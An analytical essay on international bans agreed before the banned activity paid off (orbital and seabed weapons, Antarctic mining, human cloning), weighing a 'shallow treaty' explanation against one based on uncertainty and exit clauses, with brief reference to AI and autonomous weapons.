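# International bans agreed before the banned activity had any payoff: orbital weapons, seabed weapons, Antarctic mining and human cloning

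## Four bans and what it means to ban something before it pays

A preemptive ban is a prohibition that states agree on before the banned activity is worth doing for those who accept the ban. It doesn't require anyone to stop an existing activity, unlike most arms control and environmental treaties, which deal with weapons governments already own or pollution they already emit. Clear cases are rare. The main ones cover weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons) in orbit, from 1967; nuclear weapons on the seabed, from 1971; mining in Antarctica, from 1991; and human reproductive cloning, from 1997. Reproductive cloning means creating a child genetically identical to another human being, living or dead.

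At least some of the governments involved acted early on purpose. In March 1969 US President Richard Nixon asked his disarmament delegation to work towards a ban on seabed weapons, as the Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* recounts. He compared the ban to the earlier agreements on Antarctica and outer space, and said its purpose was to stop an arms race "before it has a chance to start".

There are two common accounts of why states accepted such terms. One is that they gave up nothing, because nobody wanted to do what was banned. The other is that they gave up something, but little enough to accept, because the bans came early and left them a way out. Which account is right affects what we can learn from these bans about harder cases, such as a ban on advanced AI, from which governments and companies already expect large gains.

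### The four bans

A state that signs a treaty announces that it intends to join. The treaty binds the state as a party only after the state has ratified or acceded and the treaty has entered into force, which usually happens once a set number of states have ratified.

| Ban | What it forbids | Agreed | In force | Parties | How parties check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | Placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space | 27 January 1967 | 10 October 1967 | 118 states | No inspection of satellites; reciprocal visits to stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies |
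| Seabed Treaty | Placing weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | 11 February 1971 | 18 May 1972 | Just over 90 states | Observation without interference, then consultation |
| Madrid Protocol, Article 7 | Any activity relating to Antarctic minerals, except scientific research | 4 October 1991 | 14 January 1998 | 42 states | On-site inspection, annual reports, binding settlement of disputes |
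| Human reproductive cloning | Creating a human being genetically identical to another | UNESCO declaration, November 1997 (not binding); Council of Europe protocol, January 1998 | Protocol: 1 March 2001 | Protocol: about two dozen European states | National law and courts; no international inspection |

Published counts of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty differ, sometimes only because they were made at different times. *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, lists 116 parties at 1 January 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* shows that Latvia joined that May and Malaysia in October, which brings the total to 118.

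The parties to the Seabed Treaty are harder to count because states can deposit their ratifications in Washington, London or Moscow. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* therefore covers only the states that signed or deposited their papers in London. The UN's disarmament office counts just over 90 parties in total. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Seabed Treaty* gives 169, which is probably an error because it is so much higher. France, a nuclear power, has never joined.

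The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Parties* lists dates when the Antarctic ban entered into force for 42 states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on environmental protection to the Antarctic Treaty* lists only 38, leaving out Malaysia, Portugal, Switzerland and Venezuela. Forty-two is a small share of the world's states, but it includes all 29 Consultative Parties, which vote on decisions under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. According to *Environment* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they have that vote because they carry out substantial research on the continent. So the states with the ships, stations and experience to start mining there have mostly accepted the ban.

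The Madrid Protocol took more than six years to enter into force, compared with less than nine months for the Outer Space Treaty. The longer wait is poor evidence that states were reluctant. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, every state that was a Consultative Party in October 1991 had to ratify first, and each had domestic requirements to meet. Japan was the last of them to ratify, in December 1997.

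The means of checking differ more than the prohibitions do. *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (the Madrid Protocol) entitles observers to enter all parts of the stations, ships and aircraft open to inspection. If two parties disagree about the mining ban and cannot agree on a procedure for resolving the dispute within 12 months, either can take it to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal for a binding decision. States use the inspection right. Japan's Ministry of the Environment notes in its summary of the 2026 Antarctic meeting, *第48回南極条約協議国会議（ATCM48）の結果概要について* (2026), that the United States visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in January 2026.

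Under the Seabed Treaty, a party may observe what others do on the ocean floor if it does not interfere, and must consult the state concerned if doubts remain. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Seabed Treaty Text* sets out the steps. There are even fewer provisions for checking compliance in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty* lists no compliance measures, only a duty to inform the UN, the public and scientists about activities in space.

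The two weapons bans are thus checked less thoroughly than the mining ban, although cheating with a nuclear weapon would matter far more. Satellites and the deep ocean are much harder to inspect than a research station, which could explain the difference on its own. The parties may also not have expected anyone to gain by cheating.

### Three conditions under one phrase

The phrase "before deployment was feasible", often used to describe bans of this sort, conflates three conditions. An activity is *infeasible* when nobody can yet do it. It is *outclassed* when states could do it but something permitted does the same job better. It is *uneconomic* when people could do it and it has no substitute, but it costs more than it returns.

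Human reproductive cloning was not feasible in 1997. Scottish researchers had just announced Dolly the sheep, the only live lamb from 277 attempts, and nobody had shown that the method could produce a human child.

Orbital weapons were outclassed by other weapons, but they were already technically possible when states signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, so "not yet feasible" is wrong for the best known of the four bans. Orbital Radar's *Outer Space Treaty Explained* says both superpowers could place nuclear weapons in orbit by the mid-1960s. That page is a weak source for a claim about military capability, but the launch record supports it. In 1961 the Soviet Union orbited Yuri Gagarin in a spacecraft of nearly five tonnes, and the United States followed with John Glenn in a capsule of more than a tonne. Many nuclear warheads of the time weighed a few hundred kilograms.

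Orbital weapons had no advantage over missiles on the ground. A missile in a silo stays within reach of its target, its crew can service it, and it arrives in about half an hour. A satellite passes over a given target only at certain times and is hard to repair. The Outer Space Treaty also let countries keep their ground-based missiles. Article IV, as reproduced by the US Federal Aviation Administration, forbids placing weapons in orbit or stationing them in space, but it does not forbid a missile that only passes through space on its way to a target, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

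Seabed weapons belong in the same class. Advances in ocean technology in the 1960s had made military installations on the seabed a real worry, but missile submarines could already hide under water and could also move. A rival that found a fixed installation once would know its location from then on.

Antarctic mining was physically possible but uneconomic. Geologists knew of coal and iron ore on the continent, but distance, ice and the short working season would have made them far more expensive than supplies from elsewhere. Governments took the prospect of mining seriously enough to adopt a convention for regulating it in 1988, which they abandoned in favour of the ban.

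Some of these bans could fit more than one category. Drilling for oil under moving Antarctic ice may well have been infeasible in 1991. Human cloning was infeasible, and most people who wanted a child also had permitted alternatives, such as donated eggs or sperm.

The distinction matters because each condition ends differently. A discovery can make an infeasible activity feasible, perhaps suddenly and in a single laboratory. An uneconomic activity becomes worthwhile when prices rise or costs fall, usually slowly and in public view. An outclassed weapon can become attractive without any improvement if the permitted substitute gets worse. For example, if a rival builds defences that stop most ordinary missiles, a weapon in orbit may become worth having even though the satellite carrying the warhead is no better than before.

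### The price of acceptance

The payoff of an activity to an actor is V − S, where V is the value of the activity and S is the value of the best permitted substitute. When states accepted the four bans, the payoff was zero or less for most or all of them, so those states gave up nothing at the time.

None of the four bans has an expiry date, however, so each also covers a future in which the payoff might be positive. What a state gives up at signature is a chance of that future, and the chance has a price:

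price of acceptance = p × (V − S) / (1 + r)^t

Here p is the chance that the activity ever becomes worthwhile, and t is the number of years until it does. V and S are the values at that date, including all later gains. The discount rate r is how much less a gain counts for each year the state must wait for it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state sees a 5% chance that some activity will be worth $100 billion more than its best substitute in 50 years, and discounts at 5% a year. The expected gain is $5 billion. Discounting over 50 years divides that by about 11.5, which leaves a price of about $0.44 billion.

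When the payoff is only 10 years away and everything else is the same, the price is about $3.1 billion. If the chance of success has also risen from 5% to 50%, the price is about $31 billion, 70 times the original figure, though the eventual payoff is unchanged. The shorter wait accounts for a factor of seven and the better odds for a factor of ten.

The discount rate matters a good deal when the wait is long. At 2% the fifty-year price would be about $1.9 billion, and at 10% only about $43 million. A government that cares mainly about the next election behaves as though its discount rate were high, so it will see very little loss in banning something that would pay off only decades later.

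A state accepts a ban when it gains more than it gives up. The gains can include a rival under the same restriction, money saved on a race neither side wants, or political credit at home and abroad. If the state in the example values these gains at $1 billion in total, it signs when the payoff is 50 years off and refuses when it is 10 years off. A similar refusal occurred in the late 1950s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Outer Space Treaty*, the Soviet Union opposed Western proposals to keep outer space free of military uses when it had begun testing its first intercontinental missile and was planning the first satellite.

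An exit clause, which lets a party withdraw or reopen the terms, lowers the price further. A state that can leave loses at most the cost of leaving, which comes from delay and damage to its reputation. If leaving would cost $10 billion, that figure replaces the $100 billion in the formula, and the fifty-year price drops from $440 million to about $44 million. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, allows withdrawal on one year's notice.

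Probably no foreign ministry worked out such a sum, and a gain in military security is hard to convert into dollars. The formula is still useful for sorting evidence because p, V, S and t are all guesses made at signing, which directs attention to what officials believed that day. A state may have expected to give up little by accepting a ban, even if it later turns out to have given up a great deal.

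States also differ in how much they give up by agreeing to a ban. In 1967 most states could not have launched a satellite, let alone an armed one, so they lost nothing by accepting the orbital ban, whatever its merits. Their signatures are almost no evidence of whether states will give up something valuable. The informative decisions are those of the few states that had the means: the United States and the Soviet Union for orbit and the seabed, and the Consultative Parties for Antarctic minerals.

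### Pressure

A ban comes under pressure when the payoff from the banned activity later rises, or when someone visibly tries to carry out the activity or loosen the ban. The payoff can rise without any open challenge, particularly in military matters, where governments keep their calculations secret. Someone with little to gain except publicity can also make an attempt.

A state's reason to leave a ban can grow just because time passes. Suppose a state accepted the invented ban at a price of $0.44 billion. Forty years later, if it has learned nothing new about its chances, the prospect it gives up by staying in is worth $3.1 billion, because the payoff date is closer. If its odds have also improved to 50%, the prospect is worth $31 billion. The price of acceptance was fixed at signature, but the state now has a much stronger reason to leave.

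How long a ban has lasted is therefore weak evidence of its strength. The Antarctic mining ban has been in force since 1998, but how well that demonstrates its strength depends on whether the continent's minerals have become more worth extracting since then.

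## The first view: the bans cost nothing because nobody wanted the thing

On the first view, states agreed to ban activities they already had no interest in. In the price formula, V − S was near zero or negative, and officials thought this was unlikely to change.

The evidence for this view is strongest for orbital weapons. In March 1958, nearly nine years before the Outer Space Treaty, President Eisenhower's science advisers called bombing from satellites one of the "clumsy and ineffective ways of doing a job" in a White House primer on space, which Gallagher and Steinbruner quote in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. In 1962 the US deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that his country had no programme to put such weapons in orbit. Many scholars have since dismissed the treaty as an easy win. In *The Province of All Mankind*, the historian Stephen Buono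 quotes Walter McDougall's verdict that as a means of keeping weapons out of space it was "all show and no substance".

Critics said much the same about the seabed treaty. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), saw "scant evidence that anyone intended deployment". Mining in Antarctica would have lost money in 1991, and nobody could clone a person in 1997.

### Why states keep shallow treaties

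The general form of the argument comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering a group of scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. The group concluded that future treaties could manage without punishment too. Downs and colleagues accept the finding and reject the conclusion, for these reasons:

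1. Governments choose which treaties to make, and they rarely put years of effort into one they expect the parties to break.
2. The more a treaty requires, the more a party can gain by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of keeping the treaty.
3. Demanding treaties therefore need heavier punishment for cheating, which governments are often unable or unwilling to provide.
4. Governments therefore mostly agree on shallow treaties, which require little that they would not have done anyway.
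5. States keep a shallow treaty whether or not it has any force, so a high rate of compliance shows little about its force.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the effect of choice with a story about school orchestras. To find out whether rehearsals matter, a school board member counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and at fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. Both counts are low, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. She can't learn anything from the mistakes until she allows for the difficulty of the pieces. The equivalent of difficulty in a treaty is depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

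Their claim about temptation rests on a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. In any one period, each country does best by keeping its own tariffs high while the other cuts. The agreement therefore holds only if cheating leads to enough periods of high tariffs to cancel the gain. To support a cut of 5%, the countries must threaten two periods of punishment. Even a threat to end cooperation forever supports a cut of only about 37%, if they discount the future at 5% a period.

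Among American arms agreements since 1945, Downs and colleagues class the Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Treaty and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as shallow. They argue that when these treaties were signed, neither superpower had a cost-effective plan for a major weapons system in space, on the seabed or in Antarctica, or a mission that seemed to need one. The 1959 treaty kept military bases and weapons tests off the continent, and the mining ban came 32 years later.

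Supporters of this view contrast these bans with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships that the great powers were eager to build. Its parties cheated, as the argument implies they would. The treaty allowed them to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

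### Royse on useless weapons, Gray on hostile states

Royse (1928) studied the conferences on the laws of war from 1856 onwards and concluded in *Aerial Bombardment* that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 left high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes lawful but condemned other weapons, including expanding bullets and, for a limited period, bombs dropped from balloons.

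Royse's best example is the small explosive bullet. A conference in St Petersburg banned it in 1868, before any army had used it in war. Airmen found it useful in the First World War, and the jurists who drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923 allowed it. This is better evidence than a list of banned weapons that were useless, because the bullet stayed much the same and support for banning it weakened once it became useful. However, governments never adopted the 1923 rules, so the example shows only what experts were ready to permit.

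Royse did not regard this as an absolute rule. He thought public revulsion, which he called "social sanction", might hold back an indiscriminate weapon for a time. Later cases are harder to fit to the rule. Jensen (2015), in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, says the crossbow was too useful for a church council's 1139 ban to suppress, but he also lists poison gas and landmines among the weapons that states restricted after using them. He thinks states usually had practical battlefield reasons for such bans, although armies had laid mines for decades because the mines worked.

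The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms agreements reflect how well states are getting on and do nothing to improve it. He drew on the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear talks after 1969. States hostile enough to need limits on their weapons can't agree on them, so arms control is, in Bauer's summary, "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies similar reasoning to Russia and China. He argues that they won't accept meaningful limits on their military build-ups because the build-ups serve their aim of displacing the United States.

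The orbital ban is a problem for Gray's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. His argument is consistent with the treaty only if the treaty was unimportant. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence. If an agreement counts as unimportant just because enemies were able to reach it, no treaty could ever prove the argument wrong.

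Some of the sceptics' complaints also count against this view. Trachtenberg objects that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 "prevented the United States from deploying nationwide defenses" against Soviet missiles. Relations were warmer in 1972 than they had been a decade earlier, but each side still had enough nuclear missiles to destroy the other. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Neither complaint makes sense if the agreements did not constrain anyone. Arms Control Wonk (2018) adds that the people who say arms control failed when it was most needed opposed it at the time, so domestic politics may have contributed to some of the failures.

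### Two explanations for the same absence

If nobody does the banned thing, the ban may be working, or nobody may want to do it. Social scientists call this an identification problem, because both causes produce the same observation and we cannot tell from it which one was at work.

Compliance alone is weak evidence of whether a ban is holding anyone back, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that nobody wants a certain weapon and that a ban is holding back a state that does. The chance of fifty years without the weapon is 98% if nobody wants it and 90% if the ban is holding a state back. After fifty years with no weapon, the analyst's confidence that the ban is holding a state back falls only from 50% to 48%.

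Other kinds of evidence can separate the two explanations much better:

- *Advocates inside government before signature.* Buono describes a US Air Force with substantial ambitions for military control of space in the decade after the first satellite, which is awkward for the claim that nobody was interested. But armed services ask for many weapons that their governments don't want. A costed proposal that reached ministers, and that they rejected with a treaty in mind, would be much more telling.
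- *Programmes cancelled because of the ban.* The timing is not enough, since governments also cancel programmes that are late, expensive or technically hopeless. The record has to give the treaty as a reason.
- *Restraint after the payoff rose.* If the activity becomes clearly worthwhile and states that could do it still refrain, lack of interest no longer explains their behaviour. Fear of retaliation still might, so this evidence doesn't prove that the treaty alone restrained them.

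Suppose the analyst now searches the archives for a cancelled programme. If the ban held someone back, there is a 30% chance of finding papers in which officials give the ban as the reason for cancelling. If nobody wanted the weapon, there is a 2% chance of finding papers that seem to show this. Finding such papers raises the analyst's confidence that the ban mattered from 50% to 94%. Finding none lowers it only to 42%, because many relevant papers remain secret and officials seldom write proposals for something they know a treaty forbids.

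### Value can change after signature

The first view concerns what states wanted when they signed, but that can change quickly, as the ABM Treaty shows. Downs and colleagues point out that in 1972 neither superpower had the technology or the budget for a large missile defence, so the treaty required them to give up little. As the technology improved, the treaty became deeper without being amended, because the same text ruled out more of what the United States would otherwise have built.

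Downs and colleagues expected the strongest party to start resisting the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limits, and by 1996 they thought this had happened. Gallagher and Steinbruner describe how the Reagan administration argued that the treaty's ban on space-based defences covered only technologies that existed when it was negotiated, which would have allowed lasers in orbit. Officials have no reason to reinterpret a treaty that doesn't restrict anything they want to do. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

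This supports the shallow-treaty argument in one respect, because the ban ended after keeping it had come to mean giving up more. It also shows that a treaty can be shallow when states sign it and restrict them later. It is harder to say how far the treaty itself delayed American defences, since the space lasers of the 1980s were nowhere near ready to deploy.

### A cheap promise can still prevent a race

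A state may have no use for a weapon unless its rival builds one. The invented figures below show how much one state values each outcome; the rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State does not build** | 0 | −10 |
| **State builds** | −2 | −6 |

The weapon is a waste of money unless the rival also builds it, in which case having it limits the damage. Let q be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will build. Building is worth −6q − 2(1 − q) and not building is worth −10q, so building is better when q is above one third. A state that puts the chance at 40% will build as insurance, and so will a rival that reasons the same way. If a treaty brings each side's estimate down to 10%, neither builds. The treaty has then prevented two weapons programmes, even though neither state wanted the weapon for its own sake.

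According to Gallagher and Steinbruner, the Kennedy administration in the early 1960s wanted to stop the Soviet Union from pursuing space weapons that it did not want either country to have. It also feared the political trouble that Soviet nuclear weapons passing overhead would cause. Washington later took a similar approach to anti-satellite weapons, keeping its own efforts small as long as the Soviet Union did the same and preparing to speed up if Soviet weapons appeared.

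Downs and colleagues concede that this kind of reassurance has value, and add that each superpower probably expected the other to retaliate in kind if it dramatically broke one of these treaties. But reassurance is a bigger problem for their method than they acknowledge. They define depth by what states would have done without the treaty, but propose to estimate it from what states were already doing or from the recent trend. In the example above, neither state has started a programme when it signs, so the estimated depth is zero, even though both would have built without the treaty. Their method will therefore tend to underestimate the depth of bans agreed early.

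The tariff model also fits such a case poorly. A country gains by secretly keeping its tariffs high while its partner cuts, but a state that wants a weapon only in case its rival gets one gains nothing by cheating if the rival complies. Confidence that the rival will comply matters more to it than a threat of punishment, so light enforcement doesn't prove that a treaty had no effect.

The reassurance argument applies less widely than the shallow-treaty argument. It works for weapons, and perhaps for Antarctic minerals if governments feared that others would start mining first. It hardly applies to human cloning, because few governments would clone people just because another country had.

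### Judgements of usefulness can be wrong

Firmage and Henry were as dismissive of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as of the seabed treaty. They cited it as an agreement on weapons "not even feasible for serious use". When they wrote this in 1975, the Soviet Union had signed the convention but was building up a secret biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

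Their mistake matters for the first view. Two well-informed Americans thought that a ban covered nothing of value, while one of its main parties valued the weapons enough to break the ban on a huge scale. The claim that nobody wanted the banned thing has to be true of each government separately, and a public statement from Washington is weak evidence of what Moscow wanted. For secretive governments, the only evidence for the claim is often that no programme was visible.

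### Which premises survive

Governments do avoid treaties they expect to break, so a good compliance record is weak evidence that a treaty changed their behavior. Anyone who wants to use these bans as precedents for forbidding something already valuable, such as advanced AI, needs better evidence than the fact that states have kept them.

The link between depth and punishment has important exceptions. Downs and colleagues admit that the treaties at the end of the Cold War cut deeply without formal enforcement. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), for example, reduced the warheads it covered by about 40%. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, which changed what Moscow would have done even without a treaty. That is plausible for START but less convincing for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which both governments signed while the Soviet state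 was still intact and which abolished working weapons. The 1987 treaty is also a counterexample to Royse's rule, though the rule still fairly describes what the Hague conferences achieved. The treaty fits Gray's view better, since relations were improving by 1987, but he would still have to explain why a treaty that destroyed more than 2,600 missiles was unimportant.

The premise that nobody wanted the banned activity is probably right for most signatories but unproven for the few states that had the means to pursue it. Where it is right, it shows only that states gave up little by accepting the ban. The ban could still have made a difference, because a government with no plans when it signed might otherwise have made some later, either in response to a rival or because the activity had become worthwhile.

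## The second view: the bans were affordable because they came early and left exits

On the second view, the few states that could have carried out the banned activities did give up the freedom to do so later. They could accept this because nobody knew who would gain, nobody in those states depended on the activity yet, and the treaties mostly let them leave. In the price formula, V − S might turn out to be large, but the price was still low because p was small, t was long and the option to leave capped the loss.

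### Nobody could tell who would gain

The political scientist Oran Young thinks governments negotiating new international rules often know neither their options nor what each option would bring them, although most theories of bargaining assume they know both. He thinks this ignorance helps them agree, and *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) sets out his reasoning. When parties don't know the payoffs, they have less reason to argue about how to divide them, so they look for terms that benefit everyone. They also expect the rules to be hard to change, so each prefers terms it could accept in several possible futures.

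Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, calls this condition a veil of uncertainty and credits the idea to Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. In his account, negotiators know whom they represent but can't predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. He distinguishes this from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people don't know their own place in society.

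Suppose two states could compete over a new weapon, and the winner would gain 6 while the loser would lose 10 (the figures are invented). If each puts its chance of winning at 50%, each expects to lose 2, and both do better with a ban. If one of them later puts its chance at 90%, it expects to gain 4.4 and will refuse a ban, as it would at any chance above 62.5%. The same two governments could therefore agree one year and fail to agree a few years later, even though the weapon hasn't changed.

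The example works only because the loser loses more than the winner gains. If the winner gained 10 and the loser lost 6, each state would expect to gain 2 at even odds, and a ban would leave both worse off on average, however little they knew. Uncertainty therefore explains bans on weapons better than it explains a ban on mining. States that can't tell where the ore lies might equally agree on rules for extracting it, and the Antarctic states adopted such rules in 1988 before turning to a ban.

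In the 1960s, the two superpowers were plausibly uncertain who would win an arms race in space. The Soviet Union had taken an early lead, but the United States was catching up. The other signatories had little to lose, so they didn't need this uncertainty to favour a ban.

Young and Gail Osherenko tested his hypotheses about successful negotiation on six Arctic cases involving the environment or natural resources. Hasenclever and colleagues report that the evidence went against only two of the hypotheses, each in only one case. But the parties failed to agree in only one of the six cases, so the study could show little about why negotiations fail.

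### Nobody yet depended on the activity

David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Neil Renic quotes in a 2019 blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). While a technology is new, governments can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive because firms, jobs and other technologies depend on it.

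Collingridge saw this as a problem for regulators, but it also suggests why an early ban is easy to accept. No organised group of workers or officers had to give up its work. In 1991 no company had an Antarctic mine to close, and most of the people who might have worked in one in 2050 had not been born. No clinic earned money from cloning people in 1997.

An early ban can also stay easy to maintain, because it discourages groups that would oppose it from forming. If nobody may invest in Antarctic mining, no industry will develop to lobby for repeal. A lack of interest decades later, which on the first view suggests that the ban never mattered, could equally be one of the ban's effects.

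In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas surveys technologies that states could have developed but didn't. His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. He thinks states were more likely to hold back if a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, if one institution controlled the work, or if the public disliked it. He also warns that people forget abandoned projects, or assume afterwards that they could never have worked.

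That warning applies to the first view, which relies on such judgements. But Maas accepts that officials sometimes stopped because they thought a project unworkable or too expensive. In many of his cases, a single government decided without any treaty. These cases are therefore better evidence that restraint happens than that international bans cause it.

Orbital weapons fit this explanation less well than mining or cloning. The US Air Force already wanted military control of space, and aerospace companies would presumably have welcomed the contracts. But the Air Force didn't yet have orbital bombs in service, with crews and an annual budget to defend.

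### Flexible terms as insurance

Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares flexible treaty terms to insurance policies. A state can revise or even renounce its commitments if the treaty brings less than it expected, which makes reluctant states more willing to join.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, makes a more precise prediction. Governments know that later events may change what an agreement is worth to them, and some will stay out unless they are protected against this, for example by a fixed term after which the agreement expires unless the parties renew it. Her model implies that states will use fixed terms more often when they face greater uncertainty or are more averse to risk, and less often when such terms are burdensome. A random sample of agreements from the four major areas of international relations supported these predictions.

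None of the four bans has a fixed term, which is a difficulty for the second view. If the future of orbital weapons or Antarctic mining was as uncertain as that view requires, Koremenos's finding suggests that states would have been tempted to set an expiry date, as they did in 1899 when they banned bombing from balloons for five years. Perhaps governments in 1967 and 1991 felt surer of the future than the second view assumes, or perhaps they relied on rights to withdraw and review instead.

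A right to withdraw should attract members in two ways, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020). It lets a state leave if others do or if circumstances change. A long notice period also protects members from a partner that would leave suddenly to exploit them.

*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives up an opportunity when it accepts terms that make a treaty hard to leave. Such a state should therefore hold out for an easy exit. A state that expects to lose power should want leaving to be difficult.

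Easy exits also fit poorly with Young's reasoning. He argues that negotiators think about the long run because they expect the rules to be hard to change. If a party can leave as soon as it learns that it would win, the ban may last only until the uncertainty ends.

### How a party can leave each ban

The treaty texts differ a great deal.

| Ban | When a party may leave | Notice | Reasons it must give |
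|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | At any time since October 1968, a year after entry into force | One year | None |
| Seabed Treaty | When it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests | Three months, to all parties and the UN Security Council | A statement of the events |
| Madrid Protocol | Only if a review conference adopts a change to the mining ban that is not in force three years later | Two years | None |
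| Council of Europe cloning protocol | At any time | Three months, then until the start of the next month | None |

The Seabed Treaty's withdrawal clause uses a formula from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A state may withdraw over events related to the treaty's subject, but it judges for itself whether they are serious enough. The condition therefore restrains only governments that are reluctant to explain their withdrawal publicly. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause, which required six months' notice.

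Leaving the mining ban is much harder. The Consultative Parties can amend the protocol at any time if they all agree. From January 2048, 50 years after it entered into force, any one of them can call a review conference, and Article 25 then sets out these steps:

1. Any proposal to change the ban must include a binding system for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.
2. A majority of the parties must adopt the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
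3. Three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties must ratify it, including all of those 26.
4. If the change has still not entered into force three years after its adoption, any party may give two years' notice and leave.

The earliest a state could leave the Antarctic mining ban is therefore about 2053. A state that wants to mine can't leave on its own, because at least 20 of the original 26 states must first vote to change the ban. Even so, the United States held out for this exit in 1991.

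The value of such a late exit depends on when mining would become profitable. Suppose mining earns the same profit every year from then on, and a government discounts future profits at 5% a year. If mining had been profitable from 1991, the 62 years before 2053 would account for about 95% of its total value as judged in 1991, so the exit would save almost nothing. If mining becomes profitable in 2041, the 12 years before the exit account for about 44%. An exit in 2053 is therefore good insurance only if the gains are far off, as most governments thought they were for Antarctic minerals.

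The cloning protocol bars derogation but allows withdrawal. A party can't make exceptions to the ban for reasons such as public health or safety, though the protocol's parent convention allows such exceptions to many of its own rules. A party that wants to permit reproductive cloning must instead leave the protocol openly, which takes three months' notice. UNESCO's declaration isn't binding, so states don't need a way to leave it.

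### Early law as material for later law

An early ban may be useful even if it fails. A research project on the timing of weapons law, which Renic discussed in a seminar at the University of Oxford, separates rules made before armies use a weapon in battle from rules made during its early use or after long and wide use. Scholars who defend the earliest rules argue that lawmakers rarely start from nothing, and instead compare a new weapon with ones the law already covers and reuse the old wording and principles. Once states have restricted a weapon, a government that wants to use it, or something similar, has to explain why the rule doesn't apply. Even a narrow or short-lived ban can supply material for a stronger one decades later.

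The seabed ban is an example of this, since Nixon cited the agreements on Antarctica and outer space as models. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* found that weaker agreements preceded all six treaties it examined. The 1980 rules on landmines, for instance, looked like a failure at first, but in 1997 states banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

Studying only successful treaties makes weak first steps seem more productive than they are, because it leaves out the agreements that led nowhere. Some people also fear that a modest rule will use up the political will for a stronger one. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes this disagreement in talks on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human decisions. The case for early law also needs a limit on how long the benefits may take. Otherwise, any failed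 ban could count as groundwork for a future one, and no failure would count against acting early.

### Too little urgency and the wrong words

Campaigners for an early ban have no victims to point to. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, drew on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts and a review of ten treaties. He concluded that arms control needs a sense of urgency, which comes from a horrific use of the weapon or the threat of imminent disaster. Project Ploughshares likewise finds that most weapons bans came only after people had seen the weapon's effects in war.

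The four bans seemed urgent mostly because of related events. Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons could do, so people feared orbital ones without having seen one used. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in 1989 came while governments were deciding whether to ratify the Antarctic mining convention, and Dolly the sheep made human cloning seem close. Young expects crises to help negotiators, as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole did in 1985. His argument therefore works best when governments are alarmed about an activity but can't yet tell who would gain from it.

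Renic suggests in *New Blog post: Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the best chance to control such weapons comes when people think a battle-ready version is imminent. But as the payoff gets closer, a ban becomes both more urgent and harder to accept. In the invented example from the first section, moving the payoff from 50 years away to 10 meant that accepting the ban required giving up seven times as much. There may be only a short period when governments care enough to negotiate and would still give up little enough to agree.

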